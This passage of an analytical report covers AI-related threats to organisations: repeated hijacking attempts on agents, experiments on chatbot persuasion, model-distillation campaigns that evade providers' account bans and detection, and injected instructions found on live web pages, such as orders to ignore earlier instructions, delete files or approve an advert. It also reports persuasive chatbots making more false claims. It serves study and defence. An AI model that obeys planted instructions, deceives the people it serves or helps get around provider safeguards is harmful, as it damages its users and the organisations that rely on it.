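Real hijacking attempts are not independent of each other. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. VentureBeat reported 78.6% for 200 attempts.

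The formula overshoots because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent does ten kinds of task, and a certain attack works 10% of the time on one of them and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts on each task would break 63% of the tasks. The attacker would actually break only the vulnerable one, almost certainly, which is 10% of the tasks. That could still seriously harm the company if the vulnerable task is paying suppliers.

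An attacker who learns from each failure also has a better chance on the next attempt. Dziemian and colleagues found attack templates that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a text that gets through at one company may work at many others that use the same model. If the attacker practises on a private copy of the agent first, Fernhill may not receive any of the first 99 attempts, which could have led it to notice and block the sender.

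## Experiments on whether AI-written messages change minds

Influence operations target people, whose reactions are harder to measure than whether an attack made an email agent forward a supplier list. Most experiments give volunteers a message, ask how much they agree with a statement, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't receive the message.

### Propaganda articles

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared how well AI text and real propaganda persuade readers. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among those who hadn't read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim. Agreement rose to 47.4% among readers of the real propaganda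 and 43.5% among readers of GPT-3's version. When a person improved the instructions to GPT-3 and chose the best of three articles, agreement reached 52.7%.

GPT-3 is long obsolete, and the test made persuasion fairly easy. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Most readers probably had no firm opinion about that, and they answered right after reading an article that asserted it.

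Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site copied other outlets' stories almost word for word until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its busiest earlier period. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both sets were persuasive, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. AI seems to have increased the site's output without making its articles more persuasive, though other things may have changed at DC Weekly at the same time.

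### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

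In the newer of two studies, talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The published figures imply shifts of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. The earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The newer study is better evidence on this point because its sample was very large.

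It also compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to argue with facts, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
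| Information about the person | 0.43 |

The method in the third and fourth rows is a form of post-training, which is further tuning after a model has learned to predict text. The researchers trained a "reward model" on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model chose one. This raised the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign could run a model that small on its own computers, where no AI company could detect the activity or close the campaign's account.

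Personalization helped little, given how much people worry about it. Giving models a person's age, political party and reasons for their opinion increased persuasion by less than one point.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but a larger share of those claims were wrong. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to argue with facts and 78% when it wasn't. Combining the most persuasive settings would produce an estimated shift of 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate.

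The false claims were probably a by-product. Telling a Llama model to make up facts increased its share of inaccurate claims but didn't make it significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that needs dozens of claims presumably runs out of good ones. A chatbot arguing against Fernhill could spread falsehoods about the company even if nobody had planned to lie.

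### Voters, debaters and canvassers

Conversations with AI can also change opinions about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Lin and colleagues found that conversations of only three to five rounds shifted opinions more than video advertisements usually do, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas a covert campaign would hide this.

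*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders without telling participants which they were talking to. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

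The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to human speed and message length, neither side was more persuasive. A campaign that uses short social media posts would therefore lose much of the advantage the AI had in these tests.

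Most of the effect had worn off among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

An organization loses money when people act, for example by cancelling a contract or complaining to a regulator. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They had models argue for causes such as nuclear disarmament in conversations with 14,779 British adults, then invited the participants to sign a real petition that required a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7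 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it won, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and method. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions most but increased signatures least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a chatbot that could combine all the methods. The shifts in opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If that carries over to business, a campaign against Fernhill would get most of its complaints from customers who were already annoyed.

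Persuasion also affected donations. In the comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same choice again about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

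The experiment closest to ordinary customer behaviour is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a free book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored". Of the readers who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to push them. But these readers had come to pick a book and had no favourite to give up, so persuading a property manager to drop software that works would be harder.

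### What a covert campaign would still need

All these researchers recruited their audience, and most paid people to read or talk. A covert campaign first has to get the attention of people who are busy and may not care. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness.

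Suppose the fake accounts attacking Fernhill approach 10,000 property managers, and 1% agree to a long conversation. If each of those 100 people moves 13 points against the company, the average opinion among all 10,000 moves by 0.13 points. If the effect then fades as it did in the follow-up survey, about 0.02 points would remain after several months.

A campaign may do harm without shifting average opinion. If the same 100 conversations worked as well as those in the second petition experiment, they would produce about 20 extra signatures on a complaint, and a regulator might well notice 20 customers complaining in the same week. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about campaigns aimed at a small, well-chosen audience than about changes in public opinion at large, though signing a petition is much easier than most actions a company would fear.

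### A rumour about a bank

One study tried to estimate the financial damage to banks. In early 2025 the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper used AI to create false headlines and social media posts suggesting that customers' money wasn't safe. Tech Monitor reports that they polled 500 UK residents, and that after seeing this material, 60.8% said they were likely to move their money (33.6% extremely likely and 27.2% somewhat likely). About 80% said they were likely to share it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025).

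The firms estimated that £10 of social media advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025), a Reuters story, lists the inputs as average deposits, the price of advertisements and the number of people likely to see them. Tech Monitor reports that the researchers assumed 1,000 advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw, which at an average balance of £8,267 comes to about £3.3 million. They raised the figure to £10.7 million to allow for people who pass the rumour on.

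These numbers are hard to believe. If 1,000 advertisements means 1,000 viewings, the estimate implies that more people would move their money than the 336 who would call themselves extremely likely to. The higher figure equals the balances of nearly 1,300 customers, more than would have seen the advertisement. And £1 million is the money of about 121 average customers, so the campaign would be spending only roughly 8 pence to empty each account.

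The estimate has at least three flaws. It treats people scrolling past an advertisement like respondents asked by a pollster to look at it. It counts stated intentions as withdrawals, although moving a current account takes effort and people have time to check the news or ring the bank. It also assumes that everyone who acts has the average balance and moves all of it. Some respondents may have been thinking of switching banks anyway, and neither news report mentions a comparison group.

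More cautious assumptions give a much smaller estimate. Suppose one viewer in a hundred reads the rumour properly, and one in ten of those "extremely likely" to withdraw their money does so. Then 1,000 viewings produce 10 readers, 3.4 people who intend to withdraw and 0.34 who do, with withdrawals worth about £2,800. These two fractions alone cut the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand. Both are guesses, and nobody has measured the real values.

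Banks still can't dismiss the danger, because one customer's withdrawal can prompt others, an effect that a survey of isolated individuals won't capture. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and Lawfare describes a surge of worried posts on Twitter before it failed. The posts were about real problems at the bank, so they don't show that an invented rumour could start a run at a healthy one. Revolut's head of financial crime told Reuters that such an event was unlikely but possible, which is about as much as the poll supports.

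### Spotting, labelling and correcting

People are poor at recognising AI text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. Text from newer models is unlikely to be easier to spot. These results don't show how well people recognise AI images or cloned voices.

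Recognising false claims is no easier in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. An organization therefore can't rely on its customers to recognise a campaign's false claims.

Labels could help people notice that a message is AI-written or promotional. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products, and marked those products "Sponsored". The share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, so the label and warning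 may have helped a little, but most people still chose a sponsored book.

A covert operator wouldn't add a label anyway. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting books, only 15% of people noticed any bias, compared with 22% when it promoted them openly. The share choosing a sponsored book dropped to 40.7%, but that was still nearly double the rate for the search page.

Warnings may work better if they give people a reason to distrust the source. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds, and it was less persuasive to those who saw it as politically biased. This suggests that if Fernhill can prove who is behind a campaign, telling customers who it is may be more useful than telling them that a machine wrote the posts. However, ChatGPT was arguing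 for the consensus among economists, so distrust can also make people less likely to accept accurate information.

The effect of correcting a message afterwards is harder to judge. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people exchange their choice for $1, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. This may understate how well corrections work against false rumours, because people can still want to read a book after learning it was sponsored, but customers who learn that a rumour about their bank was false no longer have a reason to leave.

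*Bank Run, Interrupted* comes closer to the bank's problem. It shows a viral panic post to depositors simulated by a language model and varies the reply they receive. The options in its survey include an email or text from the bank and a message from the Federal Reserve. The study checks the simulated answers against human ones, but these are yes-or-no answers about whether the person would withdraw, so like the British poll, they measure intention rather than action. A bank could use the method to choose which messages to try first. To find out whether a message keeps deposits in place, it would have to compare withdrawals by customers who did and didn't receive it.

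## Copying campaigns that AI companies saw in their logs

In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported activity in their logs from customers who seemed to be copying their models. Together these accounts are good evidence that adversarial distillation happens on a large scale. They are also accusations against competitors, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them.

### The accusations in order

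On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security adds that, by OpenAI's account, DeepSeek employees had written code to access those models. The same day, Google reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts. Google called this theft of intellectual property but didn't name a culprit, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

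On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns to copy its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges, each a request and a reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

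In July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, as Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reported. Then, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, the company accused seven Chinese labs and gave figures for five:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
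|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies and asserted that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also asserted that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

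On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed a little activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it shut the operation down, the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

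### How copyists get access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab has to get access through someone else. Resellers called transfer stations open thousands of accounts under false names and pay with fake or stolen cards. Some use API keys stolen from legitimate companies.

Remler and Hayum (2026) describe this market in a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Many of the customers are ordinary developers and researchers who want a model they can't buy at home. The leading Claude reseller on Chinese shopping sites has made over 50,000 sales. Another company, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses, so it evidently expects to lose accounts.

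Banning one of a reseller's accounts achieves little if the reseller has others. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Copyists also spread their requests over several legitimate services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, and routing services such as OpenRouter forward each request to whichever provider is cheapest or best suited to it. OpenRouter may contact the provider under its own name instead of the copyist's.

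A lab can also collect a model's answers from other people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it exists to collect transcripts.

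Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Forwarding requests gives a lab realistic questions as well as good answers, but it can also expose customers' secrets. An engineer who thought they were using Kimi sent Claude internal code and working credentials from several large Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded credentials for a Russian government database.

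These customers took no part in the copying. An organization that buys a cheap model, or cheap access to an expensive one, may be sending its documents to a company it has never heard of.

### What they use the answers for

Remler and Hayum distinguish four uses. The most obvious is to have the stronger model write tasks and solutions as training examples for the student model.

The second is to collect reasoning traces. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another lab tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few techniques that worked. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, much as the "expander" model did in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments.

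Third, a lab can use the stronger model to clean its training data. Zhipu sent reasoning it had captured from Claude back through Claude to be cleaned.

The fourth use is grading. DeepSeek had Claude score attempts against a list of criteria, to guide reinforcement learning. A provider can't prevent this by hiding the model's reasoning, because the reply may be only a number.

MiniMax's campaign also involved prompt injection. Its staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop their own software, and the three agencies say that MiniMax tried to trick the agent into believing it was a MiniMax product. They don't say why or whether it worked. MiniMax may have done it because a student trained on Claude's transcripts may introduce itself as Claude, which would embarrass a company selling it under another name. Unlike the planted invoice in Fernhill's mailbox, this injection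 came from the agent's own user, so it didn't give MiniMax access to anyone else's data.

### What gives a copyist away

Remler and Hayum sort the evidence available to defenders into four kinds of signal:

| Signal | What a defender looks for | How a copyist hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Many similar requests for reasoning, grades or training examples | Rewording helps, but the model still has to receive the request |
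| Identity | Shared payment cards, new accounts, false names | Buying or stealing other people's credentials |
| Network | Internet addresses that don't fit the customer's stated location | Sending traffic through rented servers and home connections |
| Behaviour | High volume, synchronized timing, sudden switches to a new model | Spreading requests over many accounts and mixing in ordinary traffic |

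A single prompt is rarely suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which any business might send. Such a request becomes evidence of copying when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

Volume per account is sometimes a good clue to copying. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account, which is one every 100 seconds around the clock. But Moonshot's 300,000 relayed requests came through 5,380 accounts over ten days, fewer than six per account per day. Users in the July campaign that OpenAI saw averaged two prompts a day on its two busiest days. A per-account limit low enough to catch either of these campaigns would also block most customers.

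A provider therefore has to connect accounts, but it often can't see enough to do so. Anthropic sees all four signals when someone uses its own API. If the same person reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. Amazon doesn't see what that person sends to Microsoft. A routing service may know who the customer is, but has no duty to tell anyone. Suppose Fernhill sold its lease checker through two clouds as well as its own website. A rival with forty accounts could open about thirteen on each, and none of the three companies would see the whole pattern.

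OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to work together against distillation, according to *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026). Sharing information would help, but the companies are cautious because exchanging it with competitors may violate antitrust rules, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider can disclose about its customers. Remler and Hayum suggest sharing hashes, which are short codes computed from suspicious prompts. Two companies with the same hash would know that they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text. The system would also have to match similar prompts, because changing a single word is enough to avoid an exact match.

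### How much they took

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming session, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of text. Remler and Hayum cite an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. Remler and Hayum conclude that even if the extracted text were divided among the three labs, each share would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude".

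It wouldn't. Equal shares would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the R1 dataset, and the shares were far from equal:

| Lab | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of R1's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |

DeepSeek's share is smaller than its own fine-tuning set, and it may be smaller still because grading tasks can have short replies. This counts only the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have taken more from Claude or from other models.

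A small amount of data can still be valuable. In the s1 study, 1,000 good examples were enough, and Anthropic reports that its own research found a significant improvement from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. So the 150,000 exchanges could have mattered to DeepSeek, though the comparison with R1's dataset doesn't support that conclusion.

The September figures are much larger and harder to interpret. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to between 1.4 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported only "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" for six companies since 2024. The agencies may have used older data or counted more narrowly. Their total presumably includes some of the same campaigns, so adding it to Anthropic's would count those campaigns twice.

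Not every exchange becomes a training example. Moonshot and DeepSeek were also using Claude to serve customers, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. An agent may resend its whole history at every step, so the same text would be counted many times.

Even an exact count wouldn't show how much the copying improved the labs' models. Remler and Hayum explain that a proper test would involve training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders don't have the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, which could be because programming skill is easier to distil or because Chinese companies worked harder on programming, since customers pay for it.

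The agencies' main argument is that well-run companies in a fierce market wouldn't invest so much in copying if it weren't worthwhile. That seems right, but it only supports the view that distillation is worth its cost to these companies, which may be low. It doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

### Whether the accused companies did it

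Anthropic has explained how it identified the companies behind the copying in more detail than OpenAI has. In February it said it had matched internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other companies. According to Anthropic, it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, the metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and MiniMax's activity fitted its product schedule. This is strong evidence if Anthropic describes its records accurately, but it hasn't released them. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

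OpenAI and Anthropic both describe much the same trick of moving hidden reasoning into a new conversation. Anthropic attributes it to Moonshot and DeepSeek, in campaigns that were running in the same month as the one OpenAI found. The two accounts lend each other some support because the companies have different logs, but the companies also share information, so their conclusions may not be independent.

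Shared resellers make attribution mistakes more likely. Some of the accounts that Anthropic connected with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that assigned all the traffic in such a pool to one company would overstate how much that company had copied, or possibly accuse the wrong lab.

The government's advisory gets either the dates or the list of models wrong. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). Later versions explain part of this mismatch, because DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and kept updating V3 until the end of that year. But the list also includes Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late September, so DeepSeek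 could not have distilled them by mid-2025.

The agencies also include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so training on its output isn't obviously misconduct. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot in the same month mentions Opus and not Fable. The advisory is therefore weak support for any particular detail, though none of this clears the companies.

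The accused companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 was not trained on reasoning written by OpenAI's models, though its base model was trained on web pages that might contain AI-written text. Their statement addressed an older accusation, not the campaigns of 2026. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no response.

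The accusers have interests beyond keeping customers. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argued in its February report that distillation explains some of the Chinese progress cited as proof that the limits have failed. That may be true, but Anthropic's support for the limits gives it a political reason to emphasise the scale of the copying. Critics also find the complaint hypocritical, because AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing. The Decoder added "yes, you read that right" when it introduced the story as a complaint about data theft.

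### Bans, refusals and altered answers

Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to a single organization and ban them together. It may also ask customers it finds suspicious for proof of identity. Johnson reports that OpenAI tightened its sign-up checks and fixed a flaw that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations.

When a model refuses a whole subject, copyists can turn to other models, including those of other companies. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because of the model's safeguards, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less protected.

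These controls also affect honest customers. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April 2026 that AI companies have had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to weigh those efforts against easy access to their products. She was speaking of misuse in general, but distillation is a hard case because the copyist's requests look so much like a customer's.

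As a more drastic measure, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copyists so that the answers are less useful for training. Copyists who are banned know they need new accounts, but they may not notice slightly worse answers.

An honest customer may not notice altered answers either, whereas one who is blocked by mistake can at least complain. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copyists, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 950 copyists and 999 honest customers. If Fernhill altered answers based on such a detector, a property manager might get a lease report that left out a break clause without warning. The customers whose requests Moonshot was passing to Claude would have received altered answers too.

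The benefit of altering answers is also uncertain. The agencies themselves report that the copying companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect, and in experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage from mildly poisoned traces. Altered answers make more sense for accounts that a provider has already tied firmly to a campaign, but the provider could simply ban those accounts.

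### What the law covers

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. ASIS International quotes him describing tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as well as tricks to expose proprietary information. The White House promises to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold the copiers accountable, but the memorandum doesn't make distillation illegal.

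A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), would go further. It would have the State Department publish a list of companies that carry out such campaigns, require officials to decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, and authorize financial sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. It had apparently still not passed in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

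Even putting a company on the Entity List might not stop it from using Claude. Remler and Hayum point out that the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API answers as a controlled export. They recommend a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to close that gap.

Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, agrees that the threat is real but warns against harming the rest of the AI industry, which routinely uses distillation. A broad ban could stop a start-up from training a small model on a large one, even with permission. A more modest bill, introduced in October, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). That guidance would suit a company like Fernhill, which has something worth copying but no team to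 investigate who is doing it.

Existing law covers the fake accounts better than the copying. Using false or stolen credentials may be wire fraud or unauthorized access to a computer. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group for reselling stolen access to OpenAI's models. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, which suggests how hard it is to enforce a judgment.

Contract law has a similar problem. A provider's terms may forbid customers to train competing models, but they bind only the person who accepted them, who may be a reseller using an invented name. A lab that buys transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

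Copyright probably offers even less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, so much of what a model writes may belong to nobody. AI companies would also be in an awkward position if they sued, because they have defended their own training on copyrighted books and articles as fair use.

A trade-secret claim looks more promising for a model's hidden reasoning, which providers take steps to protect, than for the answers they give any paying customer. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering but forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. A court might therefore have to decide whether questioning a model through accounts in false names is reverse engineering or misrepresentation.

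## Injected instructions found on the web and in live products

AI companies can find campaigns to copy their models in their own logs, but nobody has a comparable record of hijacked agents. Malicious instructions can be planted on any web page or in any mailbox, and the agent that reads them may belong to anyone. Security companies have found such instructions on live websites, researchers have hijacked products in use, and a few reports describe losses.

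### Hostile text on web pages

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Software first picked out pages with typical phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Most of these matches were harmless, because articles that explain prompt injection contain the same phrases. Google's Gemini model then checked whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

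The injected texts included pranks, notes to help AI systems summarize a page properly, and attempts to make an assistant recommend a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to send those systems to a page that never finished loading. A small number of the texts were attempts to steal data, but Google's example was a website author's experiment. Others were instructions for an agent to delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work.

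The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no page counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Google scanned the pages but did not observe any agents reading them, so the 32% is a rise in crude attempts, whether or not they worked.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers fewer pages in more detail. It presents twelve cases and 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injected instructions. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 rates severity by what the instructions would make an agent do, because defenders rarely see whether an attack worked. A one-line instruction to delete a database is rated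 critical even if no agent would follow it.

Apart from those twelve, Unit 42 describes a clearly serious attack. A page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and fake customer comments, contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some of the text claimed that a compliance team had already checked it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attempt of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a live ad checker.

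Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten live pages found by the security company Forcepoint. Two contained instructions meant to get money out of an agent, one to delete what looks like a backup folder, and one to obtain a secret API key. Some of the others are hard to take seriously. One contained a request for a poem about corn, and another was labeled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case a person read the code. Even the instructions for obtaining the API key included an order not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the prize in a hacking exercise.

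Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and took this as a sign of organized tooling, though it could also have spread through people copying jokes from each other. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### A three-dollar licence

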